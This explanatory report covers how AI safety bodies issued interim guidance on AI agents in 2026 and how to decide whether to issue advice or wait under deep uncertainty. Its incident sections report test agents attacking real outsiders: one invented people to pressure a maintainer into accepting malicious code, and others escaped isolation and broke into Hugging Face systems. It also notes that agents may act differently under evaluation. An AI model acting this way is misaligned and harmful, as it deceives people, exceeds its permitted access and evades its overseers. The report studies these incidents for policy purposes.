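# Issuing interim safety guidance for fast-moving AI deployments under deep uncertainty

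## What interim safety guidance is and who issues it

Interim safety guidance is advice that an organisation issues for immediate use, on incomplete evidence, and expects to revise or replace. Health agencies issue it in epidemics, when doctors have to treat patients before any clinical trial has finished. Organisations that advise on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to issue it too, because companies deploy AI systems faster than researchers can find out how the systems fail.

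Events in Britain in the summer of 2026 show how the need for interim guidance arises. New Business reported that ordinary organisations, as well as research laboratories, were by then using AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and access to tools and then takes actions itself, such as answering a company's email, changing its software or placing its orders. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Its staff had been setting agents a hacking exercise, which they ran 122 times using seven models. They had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see the most that the models could do.

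AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, accounted for 17 of them. In the worst episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no sign that anyone came to harm. AISI was cautious in its conclusions because it had seen only a small number of events under very specific conditions. It could not say how likely such behaviour is outside a test, and it was unsure when the agent had understood that its targets were real.

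On 20 August, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents in a blog post. The NCSC was still writing formal guidance with partners, and that guidance will eventually replace the interim advice, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A firm about to connect an agent to its own systems could not easily wait for the formal version.

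### Three conditions

Interim guidance is advice that its issuer wants people to act on now, even though the evidence is incomplete and the issuer expects to revise or replace it. The NCSC's blog post meets all three conditions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency wrote the post to help organisations that are deploying agents in the meantime, and it expects good practice to change as the evidence grows.

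Evidence is never complete, so the condition that evidence be "incomplete" has to mean that the issuer knows of an open question whose answer could change the advice. One such question is how often AI agents attack outsiders when nobody is testing them. If the answer turned out to be "almost never", the issuer might drop its more burdensome precautions.

The expectation of replacement raises a similar difficulty, since every guideline is eventually revised. Guidance is interim only if the issuer expected to replace it when publishing it. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a standing guideline, SP 800-61, on responding to cyber security incidents. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on incidents involving AI, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of SP 800-61 as future work. SP 800-61 is still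 not interim guidance, because NIST issued it as settled advice and the case for changing it came later.

(The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". The US federal government adopted the phrase in 2026 in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts call it more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. An "SI agent" in an American document is what British and Australian agencies call an AI agent.)

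A publication can meet the conditions without the word "interim" in its title. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, released "Version 1.0" of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies want readers to act at once, but they describe the field as fast-evolving and expect new technical solutions to "continue to reshape the details of implementation". They do not say that the ten practices themselves are provisional, so the details are interim, while the practices read as more or less permanent.

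### Neighbouring instruments

Several other kinds of document resemble interim guidance, and a reader who confuses them may act too early or too late, or act because they wrongly believe they must.

An agency that publishes a draft for comment wants objections from readers and does not yet ask anyone to act on the text. NIST opened one such draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. It covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

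A security alert is urgent, but the evidence behind it is usually firm. The issuer has found a particular flaw or attacker, names the products at risk and tells their owners what to do. The alert has served its purpose once they have done it. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, points to one example, a US federal advisory about the software company Ivanti.

Technical standards are among the slowest forms of guidance to produce. A standards organisation drafts the standard, and its members agree on the wording through a formal procedure. The result is precise enough for an assessor to check a product against it. The European standards organisation ETSI has published one for AI, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Bodies often issue interim guidance because a standard would take too long.

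Unlike guidance, binding rules carry legal consequences for those who ignore them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The American practices of October 2026 also include a step called "Notify Government", but skipping it breaks no law.

Finally, a company's commitment is a promise about its own conduct, whereas guidance is advice to others. One example is the voluntary safety pact that President Trump unveiled in September 2026 after meeting executives from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Such a commitment may rest on the same thin evidence as interim guidance, but the company that makes it also decides whether to keep it.

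In practice these categories overlap, especially drafts and guidance. Early in 2026 NIST published a first draft of AI 800-2, on how to test language models with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* called the practices "preliminary" and asked for comments by 31 March. That summer an international network of government AI institutes, with ten members including Kenya and Japan, completed its own first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explained that the network's guidance builds on existing publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2".

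An evaluator who adopted the draft's methods in the spring was using as guidance a text that NIST had offered for criticism. Judged by how readers used it, the text was interim guidance, but the definition above goes by the issuer's intention, which makes it a draft. For most purposes intention is the better test, because an issuer can control its own intention and label the text accordingly. Yet the harm from a mistake depends on how people use the text. If evaluators have built their tests around a draft and NIST then changes its method, their old and new results may no longer be comparable. An issuer that knows people are following its draft therefore has the same reason to announce and explain changes as it would with guidance.

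### The safety bodies and their powers

Safety bodies are the government AI institutes, cyber security agencies, standards agencies and industry forums that advise on AI risk. Few of them can compel an AI company to do anything.

AISI, founded in November 2023, evaluates leading models, often before their developers release them. It has no legal power to make companies share those models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. This dependence is serious because AISI already writes its advice on incomplete evidence, and the companies it advises on can cut that evidence off. The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, is also an adviser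 and not a regulator.

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced the conversion of its US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 the centre was signing documents as CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new name in full and describes the centre's duties. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also charged with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a policy aim that readers abroad may reasonably consider when weighing its advice.

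The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects US government networks and helps operators of critical services protect theirs. It can issue directives that federal civilian agencies must obey, but the October practices, which it wrote with NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), are voluntary for everyone. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, runs that country's cyber security centre. It wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which is also voluntary, with CISA, the NSA, the NCSC and the cyber security centres of Canada and New Zealand.

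The EU AI Office is the exception. It is part of the European Commission, and the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The office also publishes non-binding guidelines, but companies are likely to read them with the fines in mind.

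The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has no public authority, but it publishes advice on safety practice and gives its members a channel for exchanging information about risks. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the May workshop, distinguished that kind of continuing exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a designated authority.

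Voluntary advice can still gain force in other ways. Large buyers, for instance, can make following it a condition of purchase. NIST announced that the US centre, while still called CAISI, had signed an agreement to support the evaluation of AI systems that the federal government is considering buying. But a body without legal powers mostly has influence only as far as people believe it, so a mistake in early advice can damage its influence more than it would damage a regulator's.

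### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary for provisional advice comes from medicine, but the July incident illustrates nearly all of it. After the incident, the NCSC faced what theorists call *deep uncertainty*, meaning that experts did not know, or could not agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. A body in that position can commission a *rapid review*, which uses stated shortcuts to search and appraise the evidence systematically within days or weeks. Much of the evidence will be *indirect evidence*, which comes from a similar case, such as another virus or an earlier AI model. AISI had relied on such evidence itself. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

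*Certainty of evidence* is how confident one can be that the estimated effect is close to the true one. *Strength of recommendation* is a separate measure of how firmly the issuer advises an action. Nobody knows how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, so certainty about that is low. A body can still advise very firmly that operators keep the ability to stop an agent immediately, because the burden of this precaution is small compared with the damage it could prevent.

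Advice also needs a way to change and to end. In a *living guideline*, the issuer monitors each recommendation continuously and changes it when new evidence justifies a change. An *update trigger* is an event, named in advance, that makes the issuer reconsider its advice. The arrival of a new generation of models is an obvious candidate, and such a trigger might have led AISI to reconsider its decision on internet access before July. Advice with an *expiry date* lapses on that date unless the issuer renews it. A *review date* is weaker because the advice stays in force even if nobody carries out the review.

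A *revision* is any substantive change in advice, and a *reversal* is a revision that advises the opposite. AISI's change to its own rules after the incident comes close to a reversal, since its evaluators must now justify internet access that they used to grant by default. Early advice can err by giving a *false alarm*, which is a warning of harm that does not come, or a *false reassurance*, which is an assurance of safety before harm that does. If agents in ordinary use never behave as Mythos 5 did in the test, some of the precautions of 2026 will look like a response to a false alarm. AISI would have given a false reassurance if it had dismissed the episode as a quirk of its test settings and some company's agent had then attacked a stranger's software.

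Anyone who issues interim guidance has to answer four questions. The first is how much evidence, or how much danger, justifies issuing it. The second is how to label the advice so that readers can tell a guess from a finding and a firm recommendation from a tentative one. The third is what will make the advice change and what will end it. The fourth is how much trust the issuer will lose when some early advice proves wrong, and whether it can do anything at the outset to reduce that loss.

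## Provisional guidance that AI safety bodies have issued

Provisional advice on AI predates the incidents of 2026. On 27 October 2023, shortly before hosting the AI Safety Summit for governments and AI companies, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to what a company's safety policy might contain. It described nine kinds of practice for developers of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

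Guidance on AI agents followed in 2026. The six-agency guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate appeared on 1 May, and the NCSC's interim advice on 20 August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, contains what the company calls early guidelines for a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI is a developer rather than a safety body, but it wrote the text as advice on what any training of the most advanced models should require. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, covers the practices that the institute considers most urgent for developers. NIST, NSA and CISA released their ten key practices in the same month. On 9 November NIST opened for comment a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which catalogues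 attacks on AI systems, particularly agents, and defences against them.

The seven texts differ widely in what prompted them and what evidence they rest on, but hardly at all in how they end.

| Issuer and date | Prompt | Delay | Label | Evidence | Updating | Expiry date shown at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 27 October 2023 | AI Safety Summit, 1–2 November 2023 | Five days before the summit | "Snapshot" | Research and contributions from companies, academics and civil society | "Regularly", with no date | No |
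| Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, 1 May 2026 | Spread of agents into critical systems | No single starting event | "Guidance" | Existing security frameworks, invented scenarios | Caution holds "until" practices and standards mature | No |
| NCSC, 20 August 2026, as Turner reported | Several incidents with AI agents | 23 days after AISI noticed its own incident | "Interim advice" | The NCSC's own research and experiments | Formal guidance will replace it | No |
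| OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | Probably its own July incident | About six weeks after it announced tighter controls | "Early guidelines" | The company's "current learnings" | OpenAI expects changes and is writing a framework | No |
| AISI, 12 October 2026 | Prime Minister's speech, rapid AI progress | 20 days after the speech | "Towards" best practice | Three years of testing and research | May feed into formal standards | No |
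| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Risk of incidents in training and testing | No single starting event | "Key practices", "Ver 1.0" | Existing security frameworks | Details will change; a list of future work | No |
| NIST, 9 November 2026 | Rapid change in methods of attack | No single starting event | "Initial public draft" | Literature review, experts, NIST's own research | Comments until 18 December 2026 | No |

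### Prompts and delays

AISI's late-July incident was one of several that summer. Another involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

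On 18 August OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August. The agency referred to several recent incidents, and ICAEW, a British accountancy body, noted that the NCSC's post followed AISI's incident report.

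The NCSC took 23 days, counting from 28 July, when AISI noticed the unusual data. The comment period alone for NIST's November draft is 39 days. But the NCSC had already been experimenting with agents, Turner reported, and was working on formal guidance with partners, so it could draw on existing work. A body that began its research on the day of an incident would struggle to match that speed.

OpenAI issued its guidelines about six weeks after its August announcement. It introduced them with a general claim that AI has entered a new era, but one of the three parts is about investigating "misalignment incidents", in which models pursue aims that their developers did not intend. The link to the Hugging Face episode is obvious, especially as OpenAI has cited that episode elsewhere in arguing for stronger standards across the industry.

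Political events determined when two of the British documents were published. In 2023 the summit served as a deadline. On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, and AISI responded 20 days later. It also gave a substantive reason, which was that AI had recently advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks. A political deadline adds nothing to knowledge of the risk, and a body that writes to one may have to publish before it has an answer it is waiting for.

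The guidance of 1 May responded to a gradual trend rather than a specific date. CISA (2026) explained that organisations were increasingly building agents into systems on which critical operations depend. The six agencies warned readers to assume that agents might behave unexpectedly. Almost three months later, AISI and OpenAI found out how unexpectedly agents could behave. A safety body can therefore issue a warning based on a trend alone, but it then has no real case with which to persuade a sceptical manager. The agencies had to use invented cases instead.

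The American practices of October are harder to link to a specific incident because NIST, NSA and CISA named none in their introduction. However, their definition of a "control incident" covers agents that take significant uninstructed actions and break the limits their operator has set, which describes both July cases well. They also defined a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. Reports of near-misses would give safety bodies evidence to act on before anyone is harmed.

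Advice that follows incidents depends on somebody disclosing them. AISI and OpenAI both published accounts of what had gone wrong in their own tests, but another organisation might have kept quiet, and no advice would have followed. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the UK's arrangements. Until governments close that gap, the timing of guidance will depend partly on which organisations choose to disclose their incidents.

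### Labels

Of the seven issuers, only the NCSC used the word "interim". It also told readers what would replace the advice. A firm reading the post in August might therefore reasonably have preferred precautions it could cheaply undo or extend later, rather than a large purchase designed around one version of the advice.

The May guidance went out under several names, none of which identified it as provisional. The New Zealand web page for the Australian Signals Directorate's text has the heading "Joint Guidance". NSA (2026) announced it as a "Cybersecurity Information Sheet" on 30 April, a day before its partners did. CISA called it guidance and urged readers to "read and implement" it. Only the conclusion shows that the advice is provisional, because there the six agencies recommend caution for as long as security practices, evaluation methods and standards are immature.

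The label "Ver 1.0" on the American practices is ambiguous. It implies that a second version will follow, but software companies customarily reserve "1.0" for the first release they regard as complete, and the readers of these practices are mostly software people. The word "Towards" in the titles of the AISI and OpenAI documents indicates that the two organizations have not reached their goal, but leaves unclear whether readers should act on the text in the meantime. AISI said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and hoped to contribute to a wider effort by industry. OpenAI went further and was already putting its guidelines into practice internally, according to 卜's Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

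The 2023 British document had the most modest description. The UK government called it a "snapshot" and a "potential menu", and said that it was for information only and did not recommend any particular combination of the practices. This modesty protects the issuer, because a list of options is hard to call wrong. It also weakens the document's claim to be interim guidance, because the government asked developers to consider the practices but let them decide which applied, so a developer that adopted two of the nine processes followed the document as well as one that adopted them all.

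NIST's November text is a draft, and only the NCSC's text has a clearer label. NIST is seeking comments on it and intends the finished taxonomy to provide a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. But security teams can use a catalogue of attacks as soon as it appears, so some readers will probably treat this draft as guidance too.

### The evidence behind the advice

NIST gave the fullest account of its evidence, which came from an extensive literature review, conversations with experts, and research by its own specialists. One would expect this of a draft that wasn't written in response to an emergency. The UK government also described wide consultation in 2023, but it gathered mostly opinions about promising practices. Companies were already using some of these practices, while others were only being considered by academics and civil society groups. Agreement among informed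 people is a sensible starting point when few results are available, but it does not establish that a practice works.

The NCSC based its August advice on its own research and experiments, and OpenAI based its guidelines on what it had learned from its own work. Both know things about agents that outsiders do not, but readers have to take the step from evidence to advice largely on trust. OpenAI, unlike the NCSC, sells AI models and would have to comply with any standard that grew out of its guidelines, so it has a reason to favour rules it can already meet. Its advice may still be good, but it would be worth having an outside body that could inspect the evidence. OpenAI did invite comments from others, as 卜 reported.

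The support for the American practices of October and much of the May guidance comes from ordinary computer security. NIST, NSA and CISA tied individual measures to entries in an existing NIST framework, which many security teams already use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners told organisations to handle agents within their established security programmes, since AI systems run on the same hardware and networks as other software. This is good indirect evidence, because security staff have long experience of what happens when a program or an employee has more access than the job requires.

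It is uncertain how far that experience applies to agents. The six agencies warned that controls designed for human staff do not always work for autonomous agents, and that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated. They also judged existing evaluation methods so immature that reliably validating an agent's security was close to impossible. They used scenarios instead of real cases, such as a procurement agent whose excessive access lets an attacker approve payments. Such scenarios help readers see how a failure could happen, but do not indicate how often it does.

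On this basis the agencies advised organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Firm advice can be defensible even when the evidence is weak, because the strength of a recommendation is separate from the certainty of the evidence behind it. But readers need to know which firm recommendations rest on weak evidence, and the documents give little indication. One list of "recommended best practices" in the May guidance includes both the long-established rule of minimum access and a proposal for scoring how far each agent deserves trust, without showing which has the better record.

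The seven issuers generally described the evidence for each document as a whole, but did not include a short note beside each important recommendation on how well supported it was. The NCSC could have used perhaps one more page to separate precautions that security teams have relied on for years from those it inferred from one summer's incidents.

### How the advice changes and ends

Nearly every issuer predicted that its advice would change. OpenAI expected its guidelines to evolve, and the Chinese report predicted changes in the coming weeks. The American agencies also listed future work, including a system for scoring the severity of incidents. Because these were predictions rather than commitments, an issuer could leave its advice unchanged for two years without breaking a promise.

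The 2023 document illustrates the problem. The UK government wrote that its list would "need updating regularly", but when introducing the list it named no date or team for the updates. It looked forward to "the AI ecosystem" developing the practices further, which in effect made no particular organisation responsible. The published text carries only its original date, so a reader today cannot tell from it whether the government still considers each of the nine processes sound.

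The NCSC did better by saying that formal guidance would replace its interim advice. It appears not to have published that guidance by early December 2026, fifteen weeks after the August post. The delay is understandable for a text that several organisations have to agree on, but it shows the weakness of promising a replacement without a date, because the interim advice stays in force until the formal version appears, however out of date it becomes.

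New evidence has arrived since August. On 28 September AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.) On 23 October AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack in July. Both results bear on questions that were open when the NCSC wrote its advice, and may or may not have given it reason to tighten that advice. If the NCSC had named findings of this kind as a trigger for an update, readers would have known to expect a statement on whether the advice had changed.

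AISI's handling of its own tests shows that a provisional measure can have a definite end. After the July incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that it had made all three and could resume most of its testing. Outsiders could check the pause against that list, but they have no equivalent for the May guidance. It recommends caution until standards "mature", and the agencies did not describe what a mature standard would look like or who would declare that one existed.

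None of the issuers displays an expiry date with the title or opening summary, and press accounts of the NCSC's advice mention none. The only firm future date in the group is 18 December 2026, the deadline for readers to comment on NIST's draft. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists the dates of first publication and last update separately on its web page, so a returning reader can see whether anything has changed. Both dates were 1 May 2026 at release. The "e2026" in the number of NIST's draft suggests that it belongs to a series of editions.

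The lack of expiry dates matters more when one body issues several texts on the same subject. The May guidance, which the NCSC helped to write, was that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work. In August the NCSC advised organisations on the extra oversight that higher-risk uses require, but a firm that had followed the May guidance would have had no higher-risk agents to oversee. The NCSC may have meant the August advice for firms that had not followed the May guidance, or it may have softened its view in the sixteen weeks between them. Neither Turner nor Mascellino reports any statement about which should prevail. The NCSC could have resolved this by explaining in August how the new advice related to the old.

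Issuers also differ in how they expect their advice to change. In its policy paper, OpenAI proposes agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as AI becomes more capable. This plan makes no allowance for advice that proves too strict. The UK government, by contrast, warned in 2023 that some of the measures on its list might turn out to be "technically infeasible or undesirable". Such a warning will make it easier for an issuer to withdraw a bad recommendation later.

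### New York City's schools

The clearest reversal of early AI policy so far comes from education. In January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, New York City's education department blocked the chatbot on school devices and networks. A spokesperson cited harm to pupils' learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of its answers. Schools could still request access to teach about AI.

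The ban lasted about four months. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted it in an essay for the education news site Chalkbeat. He attributed the ban to "knee-jerk fear" that had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers. He added that pupils would need to understand it in their future work.

In September 2026 the city changed course again and barred elementary and middle school pupils from using generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The ban does not cover high schools, which suggests that pupils' age was a major factor in the decision.

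A school system's ban on its own networks is a rule, whereas the agencies' documents are advice, but the definitions of revision and reversal apply equally well to both. The decision of May 2023 was a reversal, and so was the decision of 2026, though only for younger pupils. The department reversed the first ban because it had come to give more weight to the benefits. Banks did not argue that the harms to learning had failed to appear, and four months would have been too short to find out, so the reversal does not show that the ban was a false alarm. Nor does the 2026 ban prove that the department was right in January 2023, since it covers fewer pupils and the products have changed greatly since then.

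The department could have made the first reversal much less awkward. If it had announced the block in January as a pause until the summer, with a list of what it wanted to learn by then, lifting it in May would have meant ending a planned measure early. Instead, the chancellor had to explain the change by criticising the department's earlier judgment.

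## Deep uncertainty and the decision to issue or wait

New York's education department blocked ChatGPT. It could have waited for studies of the chatbot's effects, but pupils would have used the tool in the meantime. Safety bodies face the same choice over AI agents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A policymaker who acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, and one who waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

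Experts do not agree on how likely each harm from AI agents is, so a safety body cannot weigh these two dangers as an insurer would. Decision theorists also disagree about what it should do in that case.

### What makes uncertainty deep

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. A fire insurer, for example, cannot tell which houses will burn next year but knows roughly how many will. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can assemble such a group.

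In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, extended the idea beyond Knight's missing probabilities. They call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which models describe how the main forces interact, how probable the different values of the key variables are, or how to value the outcomes. For example, two officials may agree on how often an agent will leak customers' data but disagree about whether a leak is worse than a year's delay to a hospital's new booking system.

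The policy analyst Warren Walker and several colleagues sort uncertainty into four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At the first level, the future is clear enough for planners to rely on past records, as with rubbish collection. At the second, planners can assign probabilities to several possible futures. At the third, they can list a few plausible futures but can't assign probabilities to them. Uncertainty is deep at the fourth level, where there are too many plausible futures to plan for one by one, or where planners know only that they don't know what the future could be.

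The future of AI belongs near the top of this scale. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The OECD's scenarios cover a similar range. It treats them as plausible futures and does not assign them probabilities (Xavier, 2026, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*).

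Deep uncertainty differs from weak evidence, although the two often occur together. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs in July. If the runs were all alike, the true rate in that test would probably lie between about 4 and 15 per cent. (They were not alike, since one model accounted for nearly all the actions.) The evidence about that rate is weak, and another thousand runs would strengthen it by narrowing the range. But no number of further runs would show how often agents attack strangers from an ordinary office, where the developers' filters are on and the tasks have nothing to do with hacking. Experts disagree about how to infer that rate from the test results, so they would also disagree about what the extra runs meant.

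Many statisticians would reject the category of deep uncertainty. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, and anyone who has to act has one, whether or not they can defend it. An observer can find it by asking which bets the person would accept. Knight conceded much of this. He wrote that when a person faces a single decision in isolation, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to their conduct, because they form an estimate and treat it like any other probability. A Bayesian might add that a safety body that publishes strict advice has already judged the danger likely enough to justify the burden, so it may as well state the probability.

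It is reasonable to ask an individual to guess the probability of harm, but a safety body is a group and may have no single degree of belief. Suppose three committee members put the chance of severe harm at 2, 15 and 40 per cent. The committee can take the average, 19 per cent, but none of its members believes that figure, and it would change if any member left. A stated probability also covers only the hazards that somebody thought to list. Bayesians can reply, correctly, that the committee must still act and that an average is better than nothing. A sensible compromise is to use probabilities but check whether the decision to issue or wait changes across the range that informed people defend. The committee can stop arguing about the number if the decision stays the same, but should otherwise tell readers that the advice depends on a guess.

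### Strict advice, light advice or silence

A small example shows how much can depend on that guess. An imaginary safety body is considering advice on AI agents, and the hazard may turn out to be severe or mild. Each option leads to a loss, measured in arbitrary units, that combines harm with the burden of precautions. Under strict advice, firms pay for heavy precautions in either case, and the loss is 20. Under light advice, the loss is only 5 if the hazard is mild, but 50 if it is severe, because light precautions prevent only part of the harm. Waiting leads to no loss if the hazard is mild and a loss of 100 if it is severe.

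| Option | Cost if severe | Cost if mild | Regret if severe | Regret if mild | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict advice | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Light advice | 50 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Waiting | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The regret of an option is its cost minus the cost of the option that would have been best in the same circumstances. If the hazard is severe, strict advice is best, with a cost of 20, so the regret of light advice is 50 − 20 = 30 and the regret of waiting is 100 − 20 = 80. If the hazard is mild, waiting is best, with a cost of 0, so each option's regret equals its cost. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is strict advice.

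A body that is willing to use probabilities can compare expected losses instead. Let q be the chance that the hazard is severe. The expected loss is 20 for strict advice whatever q is, 50q + 5(1 − q), or 5 + 45q, for light advice, and 100q for waiting. Light advice has the lowest expected loss when q is between 1/11 (about 9 per cent) and 1/3. Below that range the body should wait, and above it the body should issue strict advice. Using the same table, the three committee members, who put q at 2, 15 and 40 per cent, would therefore choose waiting, light advice and strict advice respectively.

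Minimising expected loss requires a probability estimate that is good enough to act on. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 10, which is reasonable for a body that makes many such decisions but less so for one facing a single catastrophe. The minimax regret rule uses no probabilities, so it gives the same answer whether the chance of severe harm is one in three or one in a million.

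The regret rule's recommendation also depends on which options and costs are in the table. If strict advice cost more than 25 in both cases, light advice would have the smaller maximum regret. Adding an option that nobody using the rule would choose can also change the recommendation. For example, a fourth option might be an official endorsement of agents, which costs 120 if the hazard is severe and brings a benefit of 15 if it is mild. The rule would reject the endorsement because its maximum regret is 100. But the best result in the mild case is now a gain of 15, which raises the maximum regret of strict advice from 20 to 35. The maximum regret of light advice stays at 30, so the recommended choice switches from strict to light advice.

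The *precautionary principle* is a less formal relative of these worst-case rules. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The principle is a useful answer to people who demand certainty before any action, but it is less useful when caution can also do serious damage. For instance, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes opponents of self-driving cars as resisting a technology that is safer than human drivers. If advice on agents led a hospital to postpone a tool that would have saved patients, both columns of the table would contain grave harm, and a body could cite the principle to justify either issuing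 or waiting.

A model with two states and known losses is too simple for deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues recommend testing each option in hundreds or even millions of computer-generated scenarios, and judging the results by the values of all the parties. They then look for a *robust* strategy, which performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across most scenarios, even if it is not the best in any. Such strategies are often adaptive, meaning that people change them as they learn.

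Analysts later applied the method to the 25-year plan of a Southern California water agency. They simulated several hundred combinations of climate and management and found that the plan failed when three things happened together: rainfall fell by 8 per cent or more, less rain reached the groundwater, and the agency missed its targets for recycling waste water. Managers who disagreed about the climate could still agree to make some cheap improvements immediately and to watch for those conditions. A safety body will rarely have a good simulation of AI agents, but it can still ask in what circumstances its advice would fail and whether it would notice in time.

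### The value of waiting

Waiting is often worth more than the table shows, because the body may learn something in the meantime. Suppose q is 20 per cent. Light advice then has an expected loss of 14, and both alternatives have an expected loss of 20. Suppose also that a study will reveal next month whether the hazard is severe. The body could stay silent until then, issue strict advice if the hazard is severe and do nothing if it is mild, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4. That is 10 less than the expected loss from issuing light advice today. Staying silent for the month is therefore better if the extra harm it would cause in the severe case is below 50, because the expected extra harm is then below 0.2 × 50 = 10.

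In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why such a delay can be rational when a decision cannot be undone, even for someone with no particular fear of risk. A government that floods a valley to build a dam cannot get the valley back if it later discovers how valuable the valley was, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*. A comparison of today's expected costs and benefits omits this value and so makes the irreversible choice look better than it is.

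Applied carelessly, the option-value argument for waiting would justify silence about almost anything. A safety body gives up very little by publishing light advice, because it can tighten or withdraw that advice later. Option value counts against advice that makes firms spend money they cannot recover, such as an instruction to rebuild their networks around one design, but it favours advice to postpone something, such as connecting an agent to the payment system. Waiting to issue advice may also allow irreversible losses, since nobody can make leaked medical records secret again.

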